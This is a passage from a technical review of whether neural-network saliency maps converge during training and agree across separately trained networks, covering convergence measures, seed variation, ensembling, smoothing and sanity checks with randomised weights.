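In *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) followed the input gradient of a small convolutional network that classifies elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 - x + 1$. For each prime $p$, mathematicians count the solutions modulo $p$, and the difference between this count and $p + 1$ is called the Frobenius trace. The network received the traces for all 1,229 primes below 10,000, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and had to predict whether the curve's rank was 0 or 1. The rank is the number of independent rational solutions of infinite order.

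The dataset contained 17,340 curves. After ten epochs of training, the network classified 99.88% of the 3,468 held-out curves correctly. To draw a map for each class, Howard and colleagues averaged the input gradient of that class's logit over the held-out curves that the network assigned to the class. They then divided each map by its largest absolute value.

After the first epoch the map looked like noise. By epoch 4 it had become smooth, with oscillations below about $p = 4{,}000$, and the maps of the two classes were close to mirror images. By epoch 7 the large values had moved to the smallest primes, mostly below 2,000. Number theorists already knew that the average traces of many curves of the same rank oscillate as $p$ grows, and in this dataset the two ranks differ most at small primes. Howard and colleagues conclude that the network gives weight to the region where this known signal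 is strongest, but not that it discovered the pattern independently.

The mirror symmetry partly follows from the loss. With two classes, cross-entropy pushes the two logits in opposite directions by equal amounts, so the last layer's weight updates for one class are the reverse of those for the other. The movement towards small primes is more informative, because the loss doesn't favour any prime over another.

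This is a clear record of a map forming, but it covers only the start of training. With 13,872 training curves and batches of 512, an epoch is about 27 steps, so the map for epoch 7 comes after about 190 steps. The map changed visibly between epochs 4 and 7, and Howard and colleagues give no numerical measure of change that would show whether it was slowing down.

### Similarity scores for sensor data and forecasts

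Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, proposed the Explanation Reliability Index, a set of scores for how stable an explanation is under small changes. One of the scores compares the explanations from successive checkpoints. Its general form is

$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the two explanations, so a score of 1 means that nothing changed.

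The most detailed experiment by Sengupta and colleagues used a two-layer LSTM, a network that processes a series one step at a time, to forecast hourly electricity demand in five Norwegian zones. They trained it with ten seeds. For each checkpoint, they averaged the attribution vectors, which hold one score per input feature, over the inputs. They then computed the cosine similarity between the averages of consecutive checkpoints. Averaged over the seeds, this similarity was between 0.80 and 0.98 for most epochs. The seeds differed most between about epochs 10 and 40, and the spread narrowed after epoch 50. The researchers interpret this as convergence of the explanations.

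These similarities look less impressive when converted to angles. A cosine similarity of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of 11.5 degrees, and 0.80 to 37 degrees. If the average map rotated by 11.5 degrees eight times in the same direction, it would end up almost perpendicular to where it started.

The stable period also came late. In all ten runs, validation loss was lowest at epoch 5, 10 or 15, so someone who chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss would deploy a network from before the explanations looked most stable. Sengupta and colleagues suggest using the similarity score to choose between checkpoints with nearly equal loss. At the checkpoints chosen this way, similarity averaged 0.91, with a minimum of 0.81.

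They also tested Integrated Gradients on two other kinds of data. One was EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity, and the other was motion data from a phone, with which the network recognises activities such as walking or sitting. Both networks had two layers and no memory of earlier inputs. The scores differ widely:

| Data | Integrated Gradients | Random scores |
|---|---|---|
| EEG | 0.68 | 0.60 |
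| Phone motion | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Electricity demand | 0.93 | 0.44 |

The paper is inconsistent about what these numbers mean. Its main table presents them as distances, where larger is worse, but its appendices treat the same values for Integrated Gradients as reliability scores, where larger is better. The appendices are probably right, because the same column of the main table gives −0.29 for SHAP, another attribution method, on the motion data, which is possible for a cosine similarity but not for a distance.

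On that reading, the explanations for the motion data changed more between checkpoints than random scores did, and those for EEG were only slightly more stable than random scores. The random scores are far above zero, so a similarity of 0.6 can't be counted as partial stability without a measured chance level.

For ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients scored 0.987 across checkpoints. The index allows several distances, and the meaning of this score depends on which one is used. If the distance is one minus the cosine similarity, the maps differ by about 9 degrees. If it is Euclidean distance, the score depends on how large the attributions are. A two-pixel map that changed from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01) would move by only 0.014 and score 0.986, even though the two maps highlight different pixels.

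### A late change under adversarial training

The clearest evidence of late change comes from adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has altered to raise the loss as much as possible. The attack is usually limited to changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Networks trained this way often show robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising.

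Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied what changes inside the network during this decline. They trained a network of the ResNet-18 type on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, and it was most robust at epoch 108. Its last layer computes the logit of class $i$ as a weighted sum of features:

$$f(x)_i = \sum_j g(x)_j\, W_{ij}$$

Wei and colleagues took the individual terms $g(x)_j W_{ij}$ as the attribution of the logit to the features. This is gradient times input, applied to the features of the last layer instead of the pixels. They averaged these vectors over attacked test images of each class and computed the cosine similarity between every two classes. High similarity means that the network recognises the two classes by the same features, as it might recognise both cars and trucks by their wheels. Adding up the positive similarities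 over all 90 ordered pairs of classes gives a single score for each checkpoint:

| | Epoch 10 | Most robust checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| Total similarity | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| Average per pair | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

The score rose until the network was most robust, then fell by almost two thirds. It fell less when training used stronger attacks, from 18.9 to 8.7 for changes of up to 12 brightness levels and from 17.5 to 8.4 for changes of up to 16. When training used a weak attack of 2 levels, the similarities hardly changed after the best checkpoint.

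Wei and colleagues explain the fall by the cost of shared features. Wheels help to tell a car from a frog, but they also raise the truck logit on an image of a car. Once the training loss is low, this becomes an obstacle to lowering it further, so the network turns to features that only cars have. They support this with a linear model of three classes, in which each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. All the features have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ when present, and an attack can shift each by up to $\epsilon$. Minimising the loss under attack always gives positive weight to the exclusive features as long as $\epsilon < \mu/2$. The shared features get zero weight above a lower threshold, which works out at

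$$\epsilon_0 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right)$$

The shared features are at a disadvantage because each one separates the correct class from only one of its two rivals. The attack targets the rival that is separated from the correct class by the weaker shared feature, whose expected value is $\mu - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. Wei and colleagues also proved that giving the shared features some weight makes correct answers under attack more likely, so minimizing the loss can remove features that are still useful. But they used the model to compare final solutions for different attack strengths, not successive stages of one training run.

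Wei and colleagues also drew Grad-CAM maps of selected images. For a photograph of a car, the map at the most robust checkpoint covered much of the car, including a wheel, but the map at the last checkpoint covered only the roof. These examples are weaker evidence than the scores. They picked images that the most robust checkpoint classified correctly under attack and the last checkpoint got wrong, so some change in the maps was likely. They also attacked each checkpoint separately, so the two maps are of slightly different versions of the photograph.

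In ordinary training, without attacks, the similarities between classes barely changed between epochs 150 and 200. The attributions may still have been changing, because if the vectors of all ten classes rotated together, every similarity between two classes would stay the same. A change in the score, as in adversarial training, does show that the attributions changed.

The late change doesn't contradict the theorems either, because the network has skip connections and its training loss depends on an attack that changes with the weights. A run longer than 200 epochs might also settle. But an explanation of a decision by the most robust checkpoint might not hold for the last one.

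### Why neighbouring checkpoints are a weak test

Dhayalkar and Sengupta and colleagues both measured how much the explanations changed from one checkpoint to the next, which cannot rule out a long drift. Suppose that every two neighbouring checkpoints have a similarity of 0.98. The map might be scattering around a fixed pattern because of noise from random batches. It might be on a random walk, with each turn in a new direction. Or it might be turning steadily in one direction. Comparing checkpoints that are further apart separates the three cases:

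| Checkpoints apart | Scatter around a fixed pattern | Random walk | Steady turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.85 | −0.03 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.72 | −1.00 |

In the last column, the signed map has reversed after 16 checkpoints, so every pixel that used to raise the logit now lowers it. This reversal can't be detected in a study that reports only the first row.

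The result also depends on how often the researcher saves a checkpoint, and saving more often makes a map look more stable. For small angles, one minus the cosine similarity is proportional to the square of the angle. If a map turns steadily by one degree per epoch, its drift is 0.00015 between neighbouring epochs and 0.015, a hundred times as large, between checkpoints ten epochs apart.

A shrinking learning rate has a similar effect. Many fine-tuning recipes lower the rate linearly to zero. Over five epochs, the average rate in epochs 2 to 5 is then 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the starting value. If the map keeps turning in the same direction at a speed proportional to the rate, the angles between neighbouring checkpoints have the ratio 7 : 5 : 3 : 1, and the drifts, measured as one minus cosine similarity, have the ratio 49 : 25 : 9 : 1. The drift falls by 98%, although only the step size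 has changed. Dhayalkar's rule would again place stabilisation at epoch 3.

Averaging can hide even large changes. If one image's map changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) while another's changes from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the average stays at (0.5, 0.5). Its similarity is therefore 1, although both maps have changed completely. Such exact swaps are unlikely, but averaging over many inputs hides changes in much the same way. Suppose each map is the sum of a common pattern of length 1 and an individual part of length 3 that changes completely between checkpoints, in unrelated ways for different images. The similarity is then about 0.1 for a single image but about 0.98 for the average over 500 images, because the individual parts mostly cancel.

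This problem affects both Sengupta and colleagues' electricity experiment, which compared average vectors, and Howard and colleagues' class maps. Dhayalkar avoided it by comparing each example's scores before averaging. But an average drift can still hide a minority of unstable cases. If the scores did not change in 450 of the 500 examples and the token order became unrelated to the old one in the other 50, the average drift would be only 0.1.

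### How to measure convergence

A better experiment would fix a set of images before training starts, some from the training set and some new, and save the signed input gradient of each image at every checkpoint. It would then compare the maps from every pair of late checkpoints, one image at a time. A normalised map converges exactly when the similarity between its versions at any two checkpoints approaches 1 as both checkpoints move later in training. The results should include the least stable images as well as the average, because someone who asks for an explanation usually cares about one particular decision.

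The checkpoints should be evenly spaced in the logarithm of inverse loss, the scale on which Ji and Telgarsky plotted their margins. Slow drift can then be detected by measuring how far the map turns each time this logarithm doubles. In the two-pixel classifier, each doubling roughly halves the remaining angle, so the turns shrink by a constant factor and their total is finite. If the turns at equally spaced checkpoints were instead 1, 1/2, 1/3, … degrees, every doubling would add about 0.7 degrees, however long the run. The turns between neighbouring checkpoints would shrink in both cases, but the turns per doubling would shrink only in the first.

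A run can include only a few doublings. Starting from an average loss of 0.1, three doublings reduce it to 0.01, then 0.0001, then 0.00000001. Ordinary single-precision arithmetic typically rounds a loss that small to zero, so the final doubling needs higher precision. On datasets where the loss levels off well above zero, the experiment has to measure training progress by the number of steps instead. It can then test whether the similarity between two checkpoints stays constant as the gap between them widens, as it would if the maps scattered around a fixed pattern.

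The learning rate should stay constant during measurement. If the training recipe lowers it, the researcher can save a copy of the network before each reduction and continue training that copy at the old rate.

The experiment should also distinguish jumps at kinks in the network's function from broader changes in the network. For each image, the researcher can compute a SmoothGrad map alongside the plain one, using the same noise at every checkpoint. If the plain map keeps jumping while the smoothed map stays stable, individual ReLU units are probably switching on and off near that image. If both maps keep changing, the network's response to the whole neighbourhood of the image is still changing.

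This requires little computing. Computing maps for 1,000 images at 100 checkpoints takes 100,000 backward passes, about as many as two epochs of training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies raises that to about 100 epochs, half of the 200 that Wei and colleagues used for a single run. The plain maps would fill about 1.2 gigabytes.

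## Experiments that compare separately trained networks

Two training runs can converge to different saliency maps. A ReLU network can have several KKT points, and in the example with two hidden units, different starting weights led to converged maps with a similarity of only 0.24. Convergence within each run therefore doesn't show how much of a map comes from the data and how much from the seed.

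High accuracy doesn't guarantee that two networks have similar saliency maps. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that two classifiers can give every input the same label and still have completely different input gradients, except close to the decision boundary. Suppose two classifiers each output the sign of a function. The first function is $x$. The second is $\sin(10x) + 2$ for positive $x$ and $\sin(10x) - 2$ for negative $x$, with a quick transition near zero. The classifiers always give the same label, but the first function has slope 1 everywhere, while the slope of the second swings between −10 and 10 away from zero. The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but experiments are needed to measure how much the maps of real networks differ.

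### How much maps vary with the seed

Some researchers train a network only to learn about the data. For example, they might train one to predict a tumour's response to treatment from tissue images, then use saliency maps to see which tissue features matter. Anything in the maps that comes from the random seed is noise to them. Woerl and colleagues set out to measure this noise.

They trained 30 copies of the image classifier ResNet18 on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The copies were about equally good, with validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image, Woerl and colleagues computed the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of every pixel's score across the copies. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the lengths of these two vectors:

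$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

For input gradients the ratio averaged 0.59, so the variation between networks was 70% larger than the pattern they shared. For one photograph of a golf ball, the bright area in a single network's map barely overlapped that of the mean map, but Woerl and colleagues picked this example because its maps varied so much.

They repeated the measurement with two other architectures (VGG19 and ResNet101), with the CIFAR-10 dataset, and with six other methods. Three of these methods have not appeared earlier in this report. SHAP estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the output on average when parts are added in different orders. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input.

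| Map | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Imagenette | Range over all networks and datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.44–0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.58–0.74 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.88 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.45–0.98 |
| LIME | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.00 |
| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.25–0.42 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.59 | 2.36 | 0.82–3.17 |
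| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.11 | 1.17 | 0.61–1.25 |

(Their SmoothGrad averages Integrated Gradients maps, not plain gradients.)

A ratio is easier to interpret as a similarity between two networks. If each map is the shared pattern plus a deviation that is unrelated between networks, the cosine similarity of two maps is about

$$\frac{\text{SNR}^2}{1 + \text{SNR}^2}$$

Averaging over 30 networks leaves some noise, so even unrelated signed maps have a ratio of 0.18. After correction for this noise, the input gradients of two networks have a similarity of about 0.13 to 0.24, and their SHAP maps about 0.03 to 0.12.

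Grad-CAM looks much more stable, but part of its advantage comes from setting negative values to zero, which gives even unrelated maps a shared positive mean. If their values were normally distributed before this step, unrelated maps would have a ratio of about 0.7. Most Grad-CAM results are clearly above that level, though the lowest intermediate-layer result is below it.

Some explanation methods use random sampling, which could cause some of the variation. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) tested this in models trained on data from online courses. Changing the model's seed changed the feature scores far more than changing the explanation method's seed.

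Woerl and colleagues also tested whether their fast training recipe caused the low ratio. Slower training with stochastic gradient descent raised the ratio for input gradients to 0.79, still below 1. They got similar results when they trained VGG19 on Imagenette with softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU, so kinks from ReLU are unlikely to be the main cause.

### Deeper networks vary more, wider ones less

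To study architecture, Woerl and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. They trained 20 networks for each combination of depth (one to four convolutional layers) and width (4 to 128 channels in the first layer). Extra layers lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. Extra channels raised it roughly in proportion to the square root of the width, as expected if a wide network averages over many parallel computations. Adding ReLU units or max-pooling caused the largest drop in the ratio.

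The most stable networks had a single linear layer. Training such a network is a convex problem, so different runs can't get stuck in separate local minima. Even these networks varied a little between runs, which Woerl and colleagues attribute to imperfect optimisation. This fits the theory for linear classifiers, where every run approaches the same map, but very slowly.

Wang and colleagues studied width on a larger scale. They used two plain convolutional architectures and two residual ones, each in five widths, with 10 to 160 channels in the first layer. They trained 100 networks of each architecture and width on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, for a total of 6,000. They then compared input gradients on the first 1,000 test images, using networks with a training loss below 0.001.

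Wider networks had more similar maps. The similarity between untrained networks was close to zero at every width, so the trend comes from training. The trend also appeared with other batch sizes, learning rates and training methods, and in vision transformers, although the maps of transformers varied much more than those of convolutional networks. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, there was an extra peak in similarity at a width of about 10. Similarity was lower on these harder datasets than on CIFAR-10.

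Depth had a less regular effect. Wang and colleagues varied it from one to five layers and found that networks of similar depth resembled each other most.

### Why a small network resembles a large one

In a seemingly paradoxical result, Wang and colleagues found that a small network's saliency map is more similar to a large network's map than to another small network's, even if the two small networks differ only in their seeds.

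Their explanation starts with the normalised map $u$ of a fixed image. Its average over all seeds at width $k$ points in some direction $\mu_k$ and has a length $R_k$ between 0 and 1. If all the networks had the same map, $R_k$ would be 1. If their maps pointed in all directions equally, it would be 0. Two networks with different seeds are independent, so the expected similarity between their maps is the inner product of the two averages:

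$$\rho(k, k) = R_k^2, \qquad \rho(k_1, k_2) = R_{k_1} R_{k_2}\,(\mu_{k_1} \cdot \mu_{k_2})$$

Wang and colleagues propose that the average direction is almost the same at every width, so that $\mu_{k_1} \cdot \mu_{k_2} \approx 1$, and that $R_k$ increases with width. Suppose $R$ is 0.2 for small networks and 0.4 for large ones. Two small networks then have a similarity of 0.04, a small and a large one 0.08, and two large ones 0.16. A small network's map is more similar to a large network's map than to another small network's because the large network's map deviates less from the shared direction.

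To test the first part of the proposal, they averaged the normalised maps of the 100 networks at each width and compared the averages. Within an architecture, the similarities were close to 1 across widths and across the two depths. This is striking because the images have at least 3,072 values, and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost perpendicular.

Wang and colleagues also found that the expected test loss falls as the maps get closer to the shared direction. The relationship is much the same whether the maps get closer through widening a single network or averaging several.

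### "Considerable noise" and "universal convergence"

Woerl and colleagues' measurements are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, even though Woerl and colleagues warn that gradients "fluctuate considerably" with training randomness and Wang and colleagues refer to a "universal convergence trend" in their subtitle.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report an average similarity of about 0.075 between the maps of single networks of one kind that had different initial weights. That is about four times the typical similarity of 0.018 between random maps with 3,072 values, so the maps have something in common. But they are still nearly perpendicular, at an angle of 86 degrees. They agree less than the maps of Woerl and colleagues, although the two papers used different networks and training recipes.

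Averages can agree almost perfectly even when single maps hardly agree at all. If two networks have a similarity of $\rho$, two averages over $n$ separate networks have a similarity of about

$$\frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For $\rho = 0.075$, this gives the second column of the table below. The third column shows the similarity between an average and the map of one more network, under the same assumptions.

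| Networks in each average | Two averages | An average and one further network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.27 |

The similarity between average maps approaches 1, while the similarity between an average map and a single network's map never exceeds $\sqrt{\rho}$, or 0.27. The "convergence" therefore describes the average map and a trend in how widely individual maps spread around it. It does not mean that any two networks of practical size have nearly the same map.

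Widening the networks would eventually make their individual maps similar if the trend continued, but averaging over several networks takes far fewer weights. If the signal-to-noise ratio kept growing with the square root of the width, as it seemed to in Woerl and colleagues' small networks, raising the similarity between two networks' maps from 0.25 to 0.9 would take 27 times the width, and so about 700 times as many weights. Averaging over 27 networks of the original width would reach the same similarity with only 27 times as many weights. Wang and colleagues also observed that averaging approaches the shared direction much faster than widening does.

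Both papers compared each network at only one point in its training, so they don't show how the similarity between networks changes as training continues. The similarity would keep rising towards 1 if all runs were slowly approaching the same map, but it would level off if they were approaching different KKT points.

### Initial weights, data order and single examples

Researchers can vary the initial weights and the order of the training data separately. Wang and colleagues found that networks with different initial weights were no more similar when they saw the data in the same order (0.076) than when they saw it in different orders (0.075). Networks that shared their initial weights but saw the data in different orders had similarities of 0.086 and 0.088 for two choices of initial weights. In Woerl and colleagues' experiment, fixing the initial weights raised the signal-to-noise ratio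 from 0.69 to 0.83, which is equivalent to raising the similarity from roughly 0.3 to 0.4. Most of the variation remained in both experiments, so the random order of the data is enough to make networks with the same initial weights produce different maps.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying only one source of randomness in each pool: the initial weights, the data order, or dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They compared two networks' maps only when both gave the same answer for the same input, so differences in the answers could not explain differences in the maps. On three tabular datasets, networks with different initial weights usually agreed least on which features mattered most. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the effects of the three sources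 of randomness differed less.

Even a single training example can matter. Black and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of several tabular datasets with different initial weights, and another 500 that differed only in which one example they left out of the training set. For each test input, they checked how many of the five features with the highest scores two networks had in common. As a baseline, they made the same comparison between different inputs to one network:

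| Dataset | Different inputs, one network | Same input, different seeds | Same input, one example left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20% | 27% | 49% |
| Adult income | 46% | 83% | 89% |
| Seizure recordings | 14% | 12% | 25% |
| Warfarin dose | 37% | 67% | 92% |
| Taiwanese credit | 55% | 76% | 91% |

On the seizure data, two networks shared fewer top features for the same recording than one network did for two different recordings. On the German credit data, typically only one or two of the five main reasons for an applicant's decision would stay the same if the network were retrained. The income and Taiwanese credit networks agreed much better, but their maps were also similar for different people. High agreement between seeds can therefore mean that the networks give nearly everyone the same explanation.

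In Black and colleagues' two image experiments, saliency maps from classifiers trained with different seeds had a correlation of 0.92 for microscope images of bowel cancer but only 0.61 for Fashion-MNIST. The bowel cancer classifiers all started from a ResNet50 already trained on ImageNet, while the Fashion-MNIST classifiers were small networks. The shared starting point may explain much of the difference, but the experiments also differ in data and architecture.

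### Averaging over networks

Averaging the maps of $n$ separately trained networks multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by $\sqrt{n}$. Woerl and colleagues give the improvement as 5.5-fold for 30 networks and 7-fold for 50. Averaging over 50 networks would raise the ratio for their ResNet18 input gradients from 0.59 to about 4.2. Two such averages would have a similarity of about 0.95, but each would require 50 training runs. Woerl and colleagues note that averaging removes only the noise from training, and that the choice of architecture and training settings still affects the result.

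Black and colleagues combined separately trained networks into ensembles. Each ensemble predicts the class that most members choose and averages the members' maps for that class. On average, this doubled the agreement between maps on key measures, and agreement increased with ensemble size.

They also developed a "selective" version, which returns no label when the vote is too close. It compares the votes for the two leading classes with tosses of a fair coin, and returns a label only if the coin would have at most a 5% chance of producing a split at least as uneven. With five members it can never return a label, because even a unanimous vote has a probability of 6.25%. With ten members, the leading class needs at least nine votes when only two classes receive any. Ensembles of ten returned no label for 3% to 6% of the inputs on six of the seven datasets, and for 29% on the German credit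 data. When two ensembles both returned a label, it was always the same one.

Abstaining also made the maps more consistent, especially on the German credit data, because it removed the inputs on which networks disagree most. But the guarantee that Black and colleagues proved covers only the labels, so ensemble members that all predict the same class can still have different saliency maps.

### Smoothing as a cheaper alternative

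SmoothGrad averages maps over noisy copies of the image instead of over networks, so it needs only one training run. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, tested whether it makes the maps of separately trained networks more similar. They split ImageNet into two disjoint sets of 500,000 images and trained a ResNet50 on each. They then compared the 500 highest-scoring pixels in the two networks' maps of the same test image.

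With plain gradients, about 57 of the top 500 pixels were the same. Smoothing with noise of 15% of the pixel range raised this to about 109, which still left nearly four fifths of the top pixels different. Chance would give about 5 at the usual ImageNet resolution of 224 by 224 pixels.

The choice of measure greatly affects the result. Ye and Farnia also used structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches and equals 1 for identical images. The two networks' Grad-CAM maps had an SSIM of 0.87, compared with 0.16 for plain gradients. But only about 99 of the top 500 pixels were the same in both Grad-CAM maps. Two blurry maps can look alike while their brightest spots are in different places.

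Smoothing also usually helped when the networks had different training recipes or architectures. One exception was a pair of newer architectures, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T. SSIM stayed at 0.20 for their plain gradients and fell from 0.27 to 0.24 for Integrated Gradients, although the overlap of the top pixels rose in both cases.

Ye and Farnia call the cost of smoothing a loss of fidelity, by which they mean closeness to the unsmoothed map. For an image with $m$ pixel values and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, they proved that the expected distance between the two maps is at most

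$$\Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

where $\Lambda$ depends on the sizes of the weight matrices. They also proved an upper bound on how much the smoothed map can change when one training example changes, and this bound falls as $\sigma$ grows. The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because it concerns maps that are not normalised. Strong smoothing can make a map shorter, which reduces the distance between any two maps even if their patterns stay equally different. The overlap of the top pixels ignores length, so it is better evidence that smoothing brings the patterns together.

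In the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(p) - \mathrm{ReLU}(q)$, smoothing makes the maps from separate runs agree but moves them away from each network's gradient. At the training image (1, 0), separate runs can end with the gradient maps (1, −1) and (1, 0), but SmoothGrad gives about (1, −0.5) for both. This smoothed map has a similarity of 0.95 to the first gradient map and 0.89 to the second.

Ye and Farnia conclude that the right amount of smoothing depends on the purpose. Someone investigating why a particular network made a mistake needs fidelity, while someone who wants to learn about the data needs stability.

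### Other recent retraining studies

Later studies confirm that agreement depends heavily on the type of map and the network. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) describes networks that predict how authentic people find an image. Across ten seeds of each architecture, Grad-CAM maps were highly consistent, and LIME maps had an average correlation of about 0.85. These values are much higher than those for input gradients.

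*FlyHack* (2026) compares 50 models of the fly's visual system, all with connections that follow the wiring of the fly's brain. Despite this shared structure, the average similarity between their input gradients was only 0.14. For ordinary convolutional networks of the same size it was −0.08, but that average comes from only three pairs of networks.

Some quantities computed from saliency maps are more stable than the maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) uses maps to score the regions of an image and measures how strongly the scores of different models correlate over a dataset. In ResNet50 and InceptionV3, these correlations hardly changed with the seed, although individual maps can change.

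Evidence for large language models is indirect. These comparisons train the same image classifier dozens of times, which would be very expensive for a large language model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares Pythia language models trained from several random seeds. It finds that attention heads that attend to the previous word develop at more similar times across seeds in larger models. This resembles the effect of width on saliency maps, but two models can develop the same kind of head at the same time and still respond differently to a given sentence.

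### Does an averaged map explain any one network?

Averaging the input gradients of several networks gives the exact gradient of their average logit, because differentiation is linear. The averaged map therefore explains the classifier formed by averaging the networks' logits, rather than any one of the networks. The same applies to Integrated Gradients with a common baseline, and to SmoothGrad, but not to unsigned maps. If a pixel has a gradient of +1 in one network and −1 in another, the gradient of their average logit at that pixel is 0, but the average of the unsigned maps is 1. Normalising each map before averaging, as Wang and colleagues did, also breaks the exact match, because it gives networks with small gradients more influence.

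The averaged map is a poor substitute for a single member's own map. With a similarity of 0.075 between networks, a small step along the shared direction changes a network's logit by about 27% as much as an equally long step along its own gradient, while a step along another network's gradient would change it only 7.5% as much. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that altering images along the average direction lowered a network's output more than altering them along the gradient of another network with the same architecture and width. The average contains information about every member, but it accounts for only 7.5% of the squared length of a member's own map, and the rest is specific to that network.

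The part of a saliency map that differs between separately trained networks affects a network's decisions as much, per pixel, as the part they share. It is noise to someone studying tumours, but it helps explain why a network classified a particular patient's scan as it did.

An average can also combine features that no single network uses together. If half of the networks recognise a car by its wheels and half by its roof, the averaged map highlights both. After viewing many maps in sequence, Woerl and colleagues suspected that part of the variation came from networks focusing on different features of the same class. Wang and colleagues describe the maps as scattered evenly around the shared direction. To test this, they sorted 1,000 networks into ten groups by how close each map was to the average. The average direction of each group had a similarity of about 0.97 to the overall average.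 But the test would give the same result if the wheel and roof networks were equally close to the average, because every group would then contain both kinds in equal numbers.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) states the conflict between stability and fidelity as a theorem about rankings of features by importance, with a computer-checked proof. A ranking is faithful if it reflects the model, stable if retraining doesn't change it, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. Suppose two equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, as can easily happen when the features are strongly correlated. A complete and stable ranking must use the same order for both models, so it is wrong about one of them. Averaging over many models avoids this by reporting a tie, but the ranking is then incomplete. In the example with the car, the tie would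 be between wheels and roof, although each network relies clearly more on one of them.

It is also uncertain whether the average shows what matters in the data. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared direction reflects the dataset more than any single model. But the near-perfect agreement they report is between networks of the same architecture, and they call the direction an intrinsic property of the architecture. Averaging over seeds can't remove a bias that all the networks share.

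Someone who needs stable explanations of actual decisions can deploy the whole ensemble. The averaged gradient is then the gradient of the classifier that makes the decision, provided the ensemble decides by average logit and not by vote. Each decision takes as much computation as running all the members.

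## Tests of whether a settled map shows what the network uses

A saliency map can converge, and separately trained networks can agree on it, without showing what their decisions depend on. For example, a method that always produced the same plain grey image would pass every test of convergence. It is harder to check whether a map is faithful, meaning that it shows what the network uses, because nobody has a list of the pixels a trained network relies on. Researchers have therefore destroyed what a network had learned to see whether its maps changed, built datasets in which only one region is informative, and worked out mathematically what a map can reveal.

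### Maps of networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with random numbers. They did this in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the input, and redrew the maps at each stage. A map that explains what the network learned should change when the learned weights are replaced.

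Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU unit, gave the same maps even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map, did too.

For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between the signed maps before and after randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. But with the signs removed, the outline of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible through many more stages. The outline comes from the image itself, because both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values. If 80% of the pixels are black, roughly as in a picture of a handwritten digit, two gradient-times-input maps with unrelated gradients have a rank correlation of about 0.98 without signs and about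 0 with them.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they memorised more than 95% of the training set. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps looked clearly different from those of networks trained on the correct labels, but their Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients maps still traced the digits.

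A saliency map can look sensible even when the network has learned nothing. This can happen in a simple network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are on. Within a uniform area the same units are on everywhere, so the map is flat. At an edge the pattern changes, so even a random filter can produce outlines. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, also produces pictures much like some saliency maps.

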